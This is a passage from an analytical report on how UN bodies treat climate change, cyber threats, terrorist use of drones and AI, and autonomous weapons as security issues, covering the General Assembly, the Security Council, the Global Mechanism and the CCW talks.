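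More governments now use the language of security when they discuss climate change. The Climate Security Mechanism reports that 41 per cent of countries' latest national climate plans refer to peace and security, up from 30 per cent in the first round. More than 40 leaders called climate change an existential threat in the General Assembly's debate of September 2025. Neither figure shows that a government changed its policies, and Oels's finding that no extraordinary measures had followed still holds for the Council. Conflict zones have also received little climate finance despite the attention to them. Andersen told the Council that between 2014 and 2021 people in severely conflict-affected countries received $2 each, compared with $162 in more stable ones.

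## Cyber threats, from the 1998 resolution to a permanent UN forum

Russia raised the subject of cyber threats in the General Assembly in 1998, and member states have kept most of the work there ever since. Governments that wanted climate change treated as a security matter, by contrast, went to the Security Council first and turned to the General Assembly when they met resistance. On cyber threats, member states have agreed on a set of norms and, since 2026, have had a permanent forum. The Security Council has debated cyber threats but has never adopted a text about them.

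In the 1998 resolution, the Assembly only asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on information security. Five years later it asked him to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, with 15 members chosen for regional balance. That group met in 2004 and 2005, and five more groups had met by 2021. Security Council Report traces two lasting agreements to these groups and their successors. One is that international law, including the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, applies to what states do in cyberspace. The other is a list of eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour, which the experts set out in 2015.

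Under these norms, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, and should help a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack if it asks. They should also refrain from cyber activity that breaches international law and deliberately damages critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. A government that considers its own operation lawful can therefore claim to respect this last norm.

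The five permanent members of the Council accept that the Charter applies online but disagree about how. Russia has argued that the application of existing law "should not be automatic", because attackers are hard to identify and networks cross borders. States also disagree about when a cyber operation amounts to an armed attack, which would entitle the victim to use force in self-defence.

The fifth group of experts ended in 2017 without an agreed report. In 2018 the United States and Russia put forward rival resolutions, and the Assembly adopted both. The American resolution created a sixth expert group with limited membership, while the Russian one created a working group that any member state could join. The two bodies had similar mandates and ran side by side from 2019 to 2021. The Assembly then set up a second working group for 2021 to 2025 but appointed no more expert groups. Russia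 now cites the working group's open membership as a reason to keep the Security Council out of cyber issues.

### Protecting systems or controlling content

The two camps also disagree about what needs protection. The United States and its allies usually speak of cybersecurity, meaning the defence of networks and data against intrusion or destruction. Russia prefers "international information security", which covers the same systems and also what people read and watch on them, including propaganda and foreign campaigns to influence public opinion.

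The choice of term changes the referent object. Cybersecurity is about keeping a network running, while information security can also be about keeping a society united or a government stable. A state that persuades others to accept the goal of cybersecurity gains international support for securing its power grid. If they accept information security as the goal, it could also claim support for blocking a foreign broadcaster or policing social media. The communist governments that Wæver studied were wary of contact with the West and would readily have accepted the idea of information security.

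China applied the broader idea to the UN itself in August 2021, during a Council debate on technology in peacekeeping. It said missions should consult the host country before using surveillance technology and should not harm the host's "national, public and information security".

In practice the two camps overlap. In September 2025 Moldova wrote to the UN about cyberattacks, disinformation and propaganda around its parliamentary elections, calling them "unprecedented Russian hybrid warfare". Governments that suspect "information security" is a pretext for censorship may therefore still see hostile content as a security problem, but they resist an international rule that would give states more authority over content.

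This helps to explain the long argument over a treaty. Russia's delegation pressed again for legally binding agreements in July 2026, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), published by a Russian information-security association. Opponents of a treaty consider the existing law and norms sufficient. A treaty would have to define what it protected, whereas each side can interpret the UN's usual phrase, "security of and in the use of" ICTs, in its own way. States have recently agreed on a binding treaty in a related field, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which 72 of them signed when it opened for signature in October 2025. But it deals with criminals and electronic evidence, and leaves the conduct of states in a conflict to the voluntary norms.

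### The Global Mechanism

The second working group held eleven sessions under Singapore's ambassador, Burhan Gafoor, according to IISD. Its most practical achievement was a directory of officials whom other governments can contact during a serious cyber incident. By January 2026, 121 states had named a contact. On 11 July 2025, the group adopted its final report by consensus, after negotiations that Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes as intense. In the report, states agreed to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly later endorsed. ICT4Peace's *Global Cyber Security and permanent Mechanism* (2026) welcomed the forum as the UN's first permanent body on international cybersecurity and as a place to call out violations of the norms.

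Governments had found it harder to agree on substance than on a permanent forum. In September 2024, negotiators of the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging UN declaration, removed a passage that would have reaffirmed the norms and addressed the misuse of digital technologies, including AI. Digital Watch reported that when the working group finished, some delegations complained about the balance between implementing existing norms and writing new ones.

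*The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, a paper from the European cyber diplomacy research project EU Cyber Direct, explains how the new body works. It runs in five-year cycles. Each of the first four years has a plenary session and meetings of two thematic groups, one on specific threats and one on capacity-building (helping states acquire the skills and institutions they need). In the fifth year, a conference reviews how the Mechanism operates but does not decide whether it should continue. The Mechanism takes decisions by consensus. Permanence should end the recurring negotiations over what comes next, which took up much of the working group's time. But it also removes the deadlines that pushed delegations to compromise.

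At the Mechanism's organisational session in March 2026, member states elected El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, as chair for two years, but could not agree on an agenda or on who should lead the thematic groups. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* records that Iran and Russia wanted the agenda to follow the mandate more closely. Others supported López's plan to organise it around the established topics of threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity-building.

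By the first substantive session, from 20 to 24 July 2026, López had secured agreement on the agendas for 2026 and 2027. She had also chosen Australia and Egypt to lead the thematic group on threats, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the one on capacity-building. Nicaragua and Venezuela objected, saying that the member states should have made these appointments.

States disagreed more sharply over whether companies, researchers and campaign groups could take part. Of the 92 organisations that applied, states blocked 50. A single government could block an applicant without giving a reason. EU Cyber Direct notes that many of the excluded organisations run or study the networks under discussion. Governments that defended the rule replied that everyone had agreed to it and that it kept politics out of the talks.

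### What states said about AI in July 2026

*Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists the delegations' main worries, including ransomware (which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays), damage to undersea cables, commercial spyware and disinformation. Speakers recalled ransomware attacks on Ireland in 2021 and Tonga in 2023. South Korea drew attention to cryptocurrency theft as a source of money for illegal activities.

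Several states, including France, Japan and Brazil, described AI as a force multiplier. They said it helps attackers find software weaknesses automatically, work faster and mass-produce convincing phishing messages and deepfakes. It also lets people with little skill or money attempt attacks that were once beyond them. Retired American officers had similarly called climate change a "threat multiplier". The force-multiplier argument is easier to accept than a claim that AI is a threat in its own right, because states have already agreed that cyberattacks are a security matter.

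The same approach limits what the Mechanism is likely to do about AI. Some delegations asked it not to repeat discussions of AI governance elsewhere in the UN. The previous working group had no mandate on AI as such, although it called for AI systems to be safe and secure in its final report. Thailand proposed that the capacity-building group start with advanced threats, including AI and the risk that quantum computers will break current encryption. Malaysia said it was already preparing to replace vulnerable encryption in its critical systems. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, also asked for work on AI security, according to CADE's *Access Now urges UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*.

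López is unusually placed to connect the two subjects because she also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which had met in Geneva two weeks earlier. EU Cyber Direct sees this as an opportunity but warns that the two processes could still run separately under the same chair.

United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session's last day, illustrates what the permanent forum does in practice. Most speakers discussed training, national strategies and emergency response teams. Russia then accused Italy of making "outrageous" attacks on it the day before and of ignoring Ukrainian attacks on Russian infrastructure. Ukraine replied that it was defending itself against Russian aggression. States can make accusations in the Mechanism, but it has no procedure for investigating them. After this exchange, a UN official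 thanked India for offering to pay for a new online portal when the UN was short of money.

Cyber threats thus meet the test of having a standing body, though their treatment is closer to Corry's politics of risk than to an emergency response. There has been little funding, and some of the practical work depends on voluntary contributions.

López had asked delegations not to let consensus turn into "an endless negotiation over every word". She circulated proposed topics for the thematic groups on 31 August, wrote to states in September about a pool of experts and sent guiding questions on 16 November. The groups are due to hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December 2026.

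### Cyberattacks in the Security Council

The Security Council has been much more hesitant. Spain and Senegal organised its first meeting on cybersecurity in November 2016, as an informal Arria-formula discussion. The first open debate on the subject took place in June 2021, under Estonia's presidency. Most speakers restated positions from the General Assembly and said little about what the Council itself should do.

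After the debate, Estonia consulted other members on a draft presidential statement in which the Council would have expressed concern about malicious uses of ICTs, noted that existing legal obligations applied and welcomed the Assembly's work. Members broadly supported these aims but disagreed about the wording on international law, and some feared that a Council text would interfere with the Assembly's talks, so Estonia dropped the draft. Much of it repeated what the same governments had accepted in the Assembly, so the venue seems to have mattered at least as much as the content.

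South Korea held a second open debate in June 2024. This time speakers focused more on specific threats, such as ransomware attacks on hospitals, and on how cyber operations affect sanctions and peacekeeping. The Council still did not adopt a text. Its only statement on technology, from October 2024, concerns scientific developments in general.

Individual incidents have been even harder to bring before the Council. In October 2019 a large cyberattack hit government bodies, courts, media outlets and companies in Georgia. Georgia described it in a letter to the Council in February 2020 but did not formally ask for a meeting. It then informally approached some members, who considered an open briefing but settled on a closed discussion under "any other business", the part of the Council's private meetings where members can raise almost anything. The discussion took place on 5 March 2020 and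 had no formal outcome. Afterwards Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States told reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Russia denied it and said nobody had produced evidence.

Lebanon got a formal Council meeting on 20 September 2024, after communication devices exploded across the country on 17 and 18 September, killing and injuring civilians. It accused Israel of setting the devices off remotely in a cyberattack, and Algeria pressed Lebanon's case in the Council. The meeting was held under the existing agenda item on the Middle East, and several members pointed out that malicious use of ICTs could cause physical harm. Russia, despite its objections to cyber debates in the Council, encouraged Lebanon to use the directory of contacts to find out what had happened and prevent escalation.

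Differences between the two cases help to explain their treatment. The attack in Georgia disrupted services, and the accused was a permanent member. The explosions in Lebanon killed people when the region was already close to a wider war, and the Council had a suitable item on its agenda. Members would probably have met over explosions on that scale whatever had triggered them, so the meeting on Lebanon is weak evidence that the Council is ready to discuss cyberattacks as such.

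States more often raise cyberattacks in letters. Albania informed the Council in September 2022 that it had broken off relations with Iran over a cyberattack on its government's systems. Iran denied carrying out the attack. Iran has itself complained about Stuxnet, the malicious software that targeted its nuclear facilities, and blames Israel, which it says had American support. Russia has accused other countries, mainly the United States, of more than 12 million attacks on its election commission's website.

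Few of these letters invoke Article 39 of the Charter, on threats to the peace. In the examples that Security Council Report examined, governments wrote of violations of sovereignty and threats to national security, but none called an incident a use of force or an armed attack. States have rarely asked for a meeting about an incident.

There are good reasons for such caution. Investigators may trace an operation to a particular computer without learning who ordered it, and a government that publicly accuses another has to expect consequences. A state that claims to have suffered an armed attack may also come under pressure to respond with force. An appeal to Article 39 is of little use if the accused state or its ally has a veto. Article 34, which Germany suggested using in 2024, would be easier to use because the Council could investigate a cyber dispute without first finding a threat to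 the peace.

### The case for and against a larger Council role

Russia has made the broadest case against involving the Council. It argues that cyber questions require specialists, that the working group gave every member state an equal voice, and that spreading the subject across several UN bodies could undo decades of work. It also says that until states can reliably establish who is behind an attack, Council meetings may become "another exchange of unsubstantiated allegations".

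China questions the Council's expertise, as it did in the first climate debate. At a meeting on ransomware attacks on hospitals in November 2024, it called the problem "highly specialized and technical" and said that other bodies were better placed to discuss it. Egypt objected on grounds of representation at the open debate in June 2024, saying that the Council should not act as a legislature that sets rules for countries outside it. Brazil feared that a second forum would use up scarce resources and make consensus harder to reach, but accepted that the Council might have to respond to "specific cyber incidents" with real effects on peace and security.

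At the June 2024 debate, South Korea argued for a larger Council role on behalf of the European Union and 63 states, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States. They said cyber operations can worsen existing conflicts and interfere with the Council's sanctions and peacekeeping missions. The Council therefore needed to follow the subject, they argued, but its work "must reinforce and complement" that of the General Assembly. South Korea itself also wanted regular reports from the Secretary-General, and Slovenia, another supporter, later suggested placing cybercriminals under existing sanctions regimes.

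This position largely meets the concerns of Egypt and Brazil. Almost none of the supporters want the Council to write rules for cyberspace, although Mozambique suggested such a role. Switzerland, then a Council member, said explicitly that rule-making belonged to the Assembly. China's point about expertise is weaker than it looks, because the Council regularly takes advice on subjects its members know little about, as it has on climate risks.

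Russia's point about evidence is harder to dismiss. The discussion of Georgia ended with an accusation and a denial, and the Council had no independent findings to help it judge between them. But Russia has a stake in the outcome, since other states accuse it of some of the attacks the Council would examine. An investigation under Article 34 could supply the missing evidence if enough members agreed to one and Russia did not block it.

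### The small-arms model

Security Council Report proposes a way round the dispute, based on how the UN deals with small arms and light weapons. In July 2001, a conference called by the General Assembly adopted a Programme of Action in which states promised to mark and trace weapons, secure their stockpiles and help one another. The Council has pursued similar aims in particular conflicts by imposing arms embargoes, appointing experts to trace supply routes and telling peacekeepers in Liberia, Haiti and elsewhere to help disarm fighters. Similarly, the Assembly could keep developing the norms on cyber behaviour while the Council considered cyber risks in countries already on its agenda.

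The comparison with small arms, where members also doubted the Council's mandate, shows that such doubts can fade. The Council took 14 years to adopt a resolution on small arms after the Netherlands held the first debate in 1999, but it used embargoes and disarmament mandates in the meantime. On the same schedule, a resolution on cyber threats would come in 2035, 14 years after Estonia's debate. The Council's paragraphs on climate risks also show that it can make progress in particular countries without first adopting a general text.

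However, an expert panel can use a rifle's markings to trace it from a factory to a militia, whereas it can rarely use computer code to trace an attack so clearly to whoever ordered it. An embargo can make weapons scarcer, but many hacking tools are cheap or free to download. The Council's arms embargoes have also mostly concerned civil wars in countries without a veto, while complaints about cyberattacks are often made against Russia, the United States or one of their allies. In the Programme of Action, states encouraged the Council to consider including disarmament in its peacekeeping mandates. The eleven cyber norms contain no such invitation, and Russia could prevent the Global Mechanism from issuing one.

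The model is thus most likely to work against armed groups, criminal gangs and attempts to evade sanctions, where no permanent member feels accused. Peacekeeping offers less scope. An independent study for the UN's peacekeeping department described "digital blue helmets" who would protect a country's networks and perhaps carry out cyber operations to protect civilians. Some member states doubted this was feasible, and the UN has since had less money for new kinds of mission.

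Agreement on small arms has itself weakened. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), says that 178 states voted for a resolution on the illicit trade in these weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee on 29 October 2026, and only the United States voted against. From 2022 to 2025, states had adopted the corresponding resolution without a vote. The committee could adopt the text despite the US objection, but in the Global Mechanism a single objection would have blocked it.

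## Terrorist use of the internet, drones and AI

Although the Security Council has no text on cyber threats between states, it has written about terrorists' use of the internet for two decades. Security Council Report finds that the Council deals with technology more consistently under counter-terrorism than under any other agenda item. This is probably mainly because all fifteen members can condemn al-Qaida, whereas a debate on cyberattacks may end with one permanent member blaming another. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, told the Council in September 2026 that "condemning terrorism remains one of those few things we all do together", according to Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones*.

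Security Council members agreed long ago that terrorism is a threat to the peace, so a government that wants the Council to discuss drones or AI as a terrorism issue only has to persuade other members that terrorists use the technology or soon will.

### Which texts bind states

The Security Council adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after al-Qaida's attacks on the United States. Acting under Chapter VII of the Charter, it ordered every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven and stop the supply of weapons to them. These duties apply to all states and have no end date. The Council also created the Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of all Council members, to monitor compliance. An expert staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), now supports the committee.

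The resolution's reference to technology is much weaker. The Council called on states to exchange information faster, including on the "use of communication technologies by terrorist groups". In Council resolutions, "calls upon" normally makes a request rather than creating a duty, as "decides" normally does. The Council first mentioned the internet in resolution 1617 of July 2005, when it expressed concern that al-Qaida, the Taliban and their associates were using it for propaganda and incitement. That resolution renewed binding sanctions on these groups, but its mention of the internet is in the preamble and creates no obligation.

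Later resolutions followed the same pattern, with binding duties on what terrorists do and requests about the technology they do it with.

| Text | What it covers on technology | Whether that part binds states |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 (2001) | Sharing information on terrorists' communications | No |
| Resolution 1617 (2005) | Concern about propaganda on the internet | No |
| Resolution 2178 (2014) | Cooperation to stop terrorists using technology for incitement | No |
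| Resolution 2341 (2017) | Protection of critical infrastructure, including cybersecurity | No |
| Resolution 2370 (2017) | Condemnation of the flow of weapons, including drones, to terrorists | Not in itself, but resolution 1373 already requires states to stop the supply of weapons |
| Resolution 2396 (2017) | Collection of biometric data and airline passenger records | Yes |
| Delhi Declaration (2022) | Drones, new payment methods and the internet | No |
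| Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles (2023) | Drones | No |
| Algeria Guiding Principles (2025) | Virtual assets, online payments and digital fundraising | No |

In Resolution 2396, the Council decided that states must develop systems to collect biometric data, such as fingerprints and facial images, and to analyse passenger records, so that officials can recognise terrorists at the border. The Council's clearest binding duty on technology is therefore a duty to use it. Resolution 2341 is the only Council resolution so far to contain the word "cybersecurity". The Council could agree on that word because the resolution covered terrorist attacks on power grids and similar systems, not attacks by states.

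Since 2022 the committee has done most of the new work through guidance. India, which chaired it that year, held a special meeting in Mumbai and New Delhi on 28 and 29 October. Members adopted the Delhi Declaration there and announced plans to draft non-binding principles on each of its three subjects. The full Council backed the plan in a presidential statement that December (Security Council Report, 2022).

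The committee finished the principles on drones in December 2023. It advised states to cover drones in their counter-terrorism laws and strategies, find ways to detect and respond to them, and share information. In the principles on finance, which followed in January 2025, it asked states to examine where new payment methods are open to abuse while preserving their legitimate benefits. By March 2026 it had still not adopted principles on the internet. Security Council Report suggests this is because the subject is politically sensitive and there are few existing standards. For drones the drafters could build on the work of the UN's civil aviation agency, and for payments on that of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Principles on online content would also reopen the dispute over whether governments should control what people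 read.

The guidance has some practical effect because CTED uses it when advising governments. In one six-month period, CTED staff visited Cameroon, Chad, Hungary, Malta, Norway and Somalia to assess their laws and recommend changes, according to the United Nations' *Joint Briefing to the Security Council on the 21st Report*. But a government that ignores the advice on drones breaks no obligation.

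### The statement of September 2026

France held the Council presidency on 11 September 2026 and called a meeting to mark 25 years since the attacks of 2001, at which members adopted a presidential statement on terrorism. The Council had already adopted statements on the subject in December 2022 and January 2025. The United Nations announced the 2025 statement, which was adopted unanimously, in *Security Council Adopts Presidential Statement* (2025). UN News was therefore wrong to call the 2026 statement the Council's first on terrorism in five years, in a report carried in Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), and other outlets repeated the error. Algeria drafted the 2025 text, and Russia objected to one version just before it would have passed, according to Security Council Report (2025).

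Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) gives the fullest account of the new text. The Council expressed deep concern about the growing use of new technologies for terrorist purposes, particularly the internet, while recognising that innovation can also help counter-terrorism. It was more specific about drones, noting that terrorists increasingly use them to attack or intrude on critical infrastructure and public places, and to traffic drugs and arms. This closely follows the Delhi Declaration, so the Council could reuse non-binding language that the committee had agreed on four years earlier. Members also urged states to cooperate against such uses, but did not create a duty to do so.

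Xinhua's account does not mention AI, although the speakers did. According to Channel Africa's *Terrorists turn global innovations into weapons, UN warns*, French ambassador Jérôme Bonnafont said terrorists were using "our own innovations against us", and members called for responsible governance of AI and closer work with technology companies. Prokerala quotes a sentence that mentions AI from what it calls a unanimous press statement, but the sentence does not match Xinhua's summary of the presidential statement.

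The negotiators had argued over which armed groups to name and how to describe new technology. Global Issues called the talks "reportedly tense", but neither it nor Channel Africa identified the disputed technology wording. Members may have removed a reference to AI to reach agreement, or the draft may never have included one. Either way, the meeting shows that Council members mention AI more readily in speeches on terrorism than in agreed texts.

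### Forecasts of AI-enabled terrorism

UN officials now routinely mention AI when they brief the Council on Islamic State. In February 2026, speakers listed "advanced" AI among the group's tools, alongside cryptocurrency and drones, according to a United Nations summary (2026). In August, an official presenting the Secretary-General's next report also said that terrorist groups were exploiting advances in AI, according to the United Nations meeting record (2026). These statements are so general that it is hard to tell whether a group has used AI to plan an attack or only for minor tasks such as translating a leaflet.

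In *The inescapable future of AI-enabled security*, Alice Martini (2026), a scholar of security and terrorism, studied how UN bodies came to talk about AI and terrorism as they do. She examined two 2021 reports by the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre and the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute, one on terrorists' possible use of AI and the other on the use of AI against terrorism online in South and South-East Asia. She coded the passages without fixed categories, grouped recurring ideas into themes and interpreted how the themes supported one another.

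Martini found that each step in the UN bodies' argument made the next seem unavoidable. The two bodies described AI as already part of everyday life and "here to stay". They called terrorists early adopters of technology and asked "whether – or perhaps better when" AI would join their tools. If terrorists were bound to use AI, the argument went, police and intelligence agencies had to use it too. The bodies admitted that they had found no terrorist group using AI directly to improve an attack, but argued that without evidence, only speculation could ensure that governments were prepared. Martini objects that this reasoning turns a political choice about surveillance into a technical necessity, which lets governments adopt surveillance without much debate.

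Her most telling example is the two bodies' use of numbers. They asked 27 experts whether terrorists would use AI maliciously, and 44 per cent thought it "very likely", 56 per cent "somewhat likely" and none "unlikely". They also had experts give three fictional scenarios a score out of five. Fake passports that helped a bomber scored 3.8, a cyberattack on a government and its vaccine 3.1, and a drone swarm that killed an activist 2.8. These figures record the opinions of a small group invited to discuss the danger, and are weak evidence of how often it will occur.

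Martini's evidence supports her account of how these two reports make their case. It cannot show that other UN bodies argue the same way or that any government bought a surveillance system because of the reports, and she does not claim that the vision she describes has become established in institutional practice. The reports also warn about bias, mass surveillance and how poorly algorithms predict what an individual will do. Martini reads these warnings as problems to be managed on the way to adoption, and sometimes they are. But if confident and doubtful passages both count as evidence that the reports treat adoption as inevitable, it is hard to say what the UN bodies could have written to avoid that criticism.

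Her criticism also leaves open whether the forecast was right. By 2026 there were documented cases of terrorists using AI, mostly in modest ways. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2024 that supporters of Islamic State were producing video bulletins with AI-generated newsreaders. American prosecutors said the person who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had used an AI chat program to research explosives. The FBI called that attack terrorism. The experts were right that terrorists would use AI, but making propaganda and looking up information fall far short of the drone swarm in the reports, and people could already do both with editing software and a search engine. The record offers little reassurance about the future, since the models of 2026 are far more capable than those the experts had in mind in 2021.

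The evidence on drones is much firmer. A speaker in a United Nations transcript traced terrorist interest in remotely piloted aircraft to a failed plan to spread a chemical agent more than thirty years ago. By the late 2010s armed groups were systematically adapting shop-bought drones for surveillance and attack, and some now use unmanned boats. The Council condemned the supply of drones to terrorists in 2017, when Islamic State was already using them in battle. The United Nations' *Addressing the Growing Threat of Terrorist Use of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) describes a July 2026 meeting where CTED, the UN's aviation agency and several governments discussed putting the existing guidance into practice. The Council has responded to drone attacks after they began, but officials are asking it to prepare for attacks using AI in advance.

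### A resolution 1540 for AI

The Council has once before required all states to keep dangerous technology from non-state actors. It unanimously adopted resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after the exposure of a network through which the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had sold nuclear technology. The existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons dealt mainly with states. The resolution, which invokes Chapter VII of the UN Charter, bars states from helping non-state actors obtain such weapons or the means to deliver them, and requires states to make it a crime for non-state actors to try. States must also account for and guard related materials, and control their export and movement across borders.

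A committee of Council members collects governments' reports on their laws and helps match those that need assistance with those that can give it. It cannot punish a government for failing to comply. Some states complained in 2004 that the Council was making law for countries that had no vote in it, an objection Egypt later raised about cyber threats. The Council nevertheless extended the committee's mandate in 2022, expressing grave concern that non-state actors might exploit advances in science and technology to obtain these weapons.

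In 2025 Morocco suggested something similar for AI during a Security Council discussion. The idea is attractive because, as with the internet and drones, the Council would not have to call the technology itself a threat.

Such a duty would first need to define which AI it covered. Resolution 1540 relies on existing treaties and on control lists, which name particular chemicals, pathogens and pieces of equipment. AI has no equivalent treaty. One possible substitute is a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. In January 2025 the United States set one at 10^26 operations, in a rule controlling exports of the most advanced models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public, and the Trump administration abandoned it in May. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same abilities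 from less computation.

The definition of a non-state actor would cause more trouble. In resolution 1540 it means any person or organisation not acting under a state's lawful authority. Applied to AI, this could include the companies that build the leading models, as well as universities and hobbyists. A government can reasonably forbid private companies to own nerve-agent weapons, but forbidding them to own AI models would close the industry. The Council could limit the ban to terrorists, but UN members have never agreed on a definition of terrorism. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's representative complained at the September 2026 meeting that the lack of a definition still hampered cooperation, Channel Africa reports.

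The drafters would also have to decide which acts to forbid. Possessing a biological weapon is incriminating in itself, but possessing a general-purpose AI model is not, since the same model may help one user write a lesson plan and another write malicious software. The duty might therefore fall on the companies that provide AI. Governments could require them to protect their models' weights from theft, refuse certain requests and check who is buying access to the most dangerous capabilities. Someone would have to test whether the companies complied, and many governments lack the staff to do this.

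Even with good definitions, software is harder to control than fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Making fissile material requires reactors or enrichment plants, which are expensive and hard to hide. Inspectors can weigh the stock, and the International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Theft reduces the stock, and detectors at a border may pick up the stolen material's radiation. A thief can copy an AI model's weights without removing the original, then send the copy abroad over the internet. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall all the copies, and users can often remove the safeguards by training the model further.

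Two things make the task more feasible. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, which governments can count and license much as they do industrial plant, although running a finished model takes far fewer. States also have relevant experience, because resolution 1540 covers pathogens as well as fissile material. Pathogens multiply and have many legitimate uses, so counting stocks is of little use, and states have had to regulate laboratories and shipments.

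The existing resolution may cover the most serious case, in which AI helps non-state actors make a biological weapon. States must stop them from making one whether they learn the method from a textbook or an AI model. The committee would not need to wait for a new resolution to ask governments how they deal with this use of AI. Cyberattacks, propaganda and AI-guided drones that carry ordinary explosives would remain outside its mandate.

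### Surveillance and censorship

Human-rights critics see a danger in how easily the Council agrees on terrorism. Resolution 1373 requires states to act against terrorists but leaves them to decide who the terrorists are. A government can label a protest movement terrorist and then cite a duty to the UN when it monitors the movement's messages or removes them from the internet. Resolution 1624 of 2005, in which the Council called on states to prohibit incitement to terrorism, raises the same problem for speech. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN's independent expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, argued in a 2023 report that governments had used terrorism to justify intrusive technologies, including biometric systems and spyware, without adequate safeguards.

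The UN's counter-terrorism bodies reply that the duties never permitted such abuse. In a presidential statement of January 2021, the UN Security Council (2021) said states "must ensure" that their counter-terrorism measures comply with international law, including human-rights and refugee law. Resolution 2396 sets the same condition for collecting biometric data. CTED has also worked with companies through Tech Against Terrorism, an initiative it launched in 2017 with the Swiss organisation ICT4Peace to deal with terrorist content while respecting free expression. In the 2021 reports that Martini studied, the UN bodies accepted that governments may limit privacy and expression, but only by law and where necessary and proportionate.

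This answers the charge that the Council's texts authorise abuse, but it does less to address the practical complaint, because the government that wants the surveillance usually also decides whether it is proportionate. CTED can criticise a country's laws after a visit, but it cannot strike them down. A government that has built a biometric database can show the committee that it has carried out resolution 2396, but anyone wrongly entered in it has no right to complain to the committee and must rely on the country's own courts or on a human-rights body that the country has agreed to recognise.

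## Autonomous weapons and military AI in the disarmament forums

Rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, would restrict the armed forces of Security Council members, whereas condemning terrorists' drones does not. Since 2013 states have discussed these weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties regulate particular kinds of weapon through protocols. They have agreed on five, including one on landmines and one on lasers designed to blind, but none since 2003. They decide by consensus, so any one party can block a new protocol.

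### Ten years of expert talks

In the spring of 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, called on states to stop developing "lethal autonomous robotics" until they had agreed on rules. Human-rights and disarmament groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at about the same time. That November the CCW's parties agreed to discuss the subject, and they held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016. They then created a Group of Governmental Experts, which all parties can attend. The group was due to hold its first session in August 2017 but did not meet until November because too few states had paid their contributions.

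In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had drafted. Under the principles, international humanitarian law, the law that limits how armies may fight, applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States should review new weapons for legality and consider the danger that terrorists might acquire them. The parties also agreed that measures should not hold back peaceful uses of the technology.

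The principles establish who is responsible but do not specify what a person must do before the weapon fires. A commander who sends out a drone to destroy any tank it finds within fifty kilometres over the next two days is responsible for the result, and so is an operator who approves each shot. The text was therefore acceptable both to governments that wanted to ban the first practice and to those that wanted to keep it.

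At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, many parties wanted to negotiate binding rules. Russia, India and the United States objected, and the conference only extended the experts' talks. In March 2022, weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia blocked the expert group's agenda, so the group had to meet informally.

In November 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair then wrote a two-tier draft and revised it from session to session. States would ban autonomous weapons that they could not use in line with humanitarian law and limit the rest, for example by restricting the types of target and where and for how long a weapon may operate. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42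 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 held that view.

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, although *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a commentary on the report, was subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?". A narrow description of these weapons can leave a ban with nothing to forbid. In 2018 China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it reserved that term for weapons with several features at once, including that nobody could stop them after launch, and few armies would want such weapons.

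During the September session, American and Russian delegates pushed to delete or weaken provisions that had wide support, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold's newsletter has the most detailed public account of the talks, but its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty.

### The call for a treaty by 2026

In July 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres published *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief on how the UN should deal with conflict. It recommended that states conclude a treaty by 2026 to prohibit autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and to regulate all others. That October he called for the same deadline in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts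 as guardian of the Geneva Conventions.

The General Assembly took up the subject in the same year, when Austria led a resolution asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution, in 2024, led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. The Assembly urged the CCW's parties in a third resolution to finish their draft with future negotiations in mind.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
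|---|---|---|---|---|
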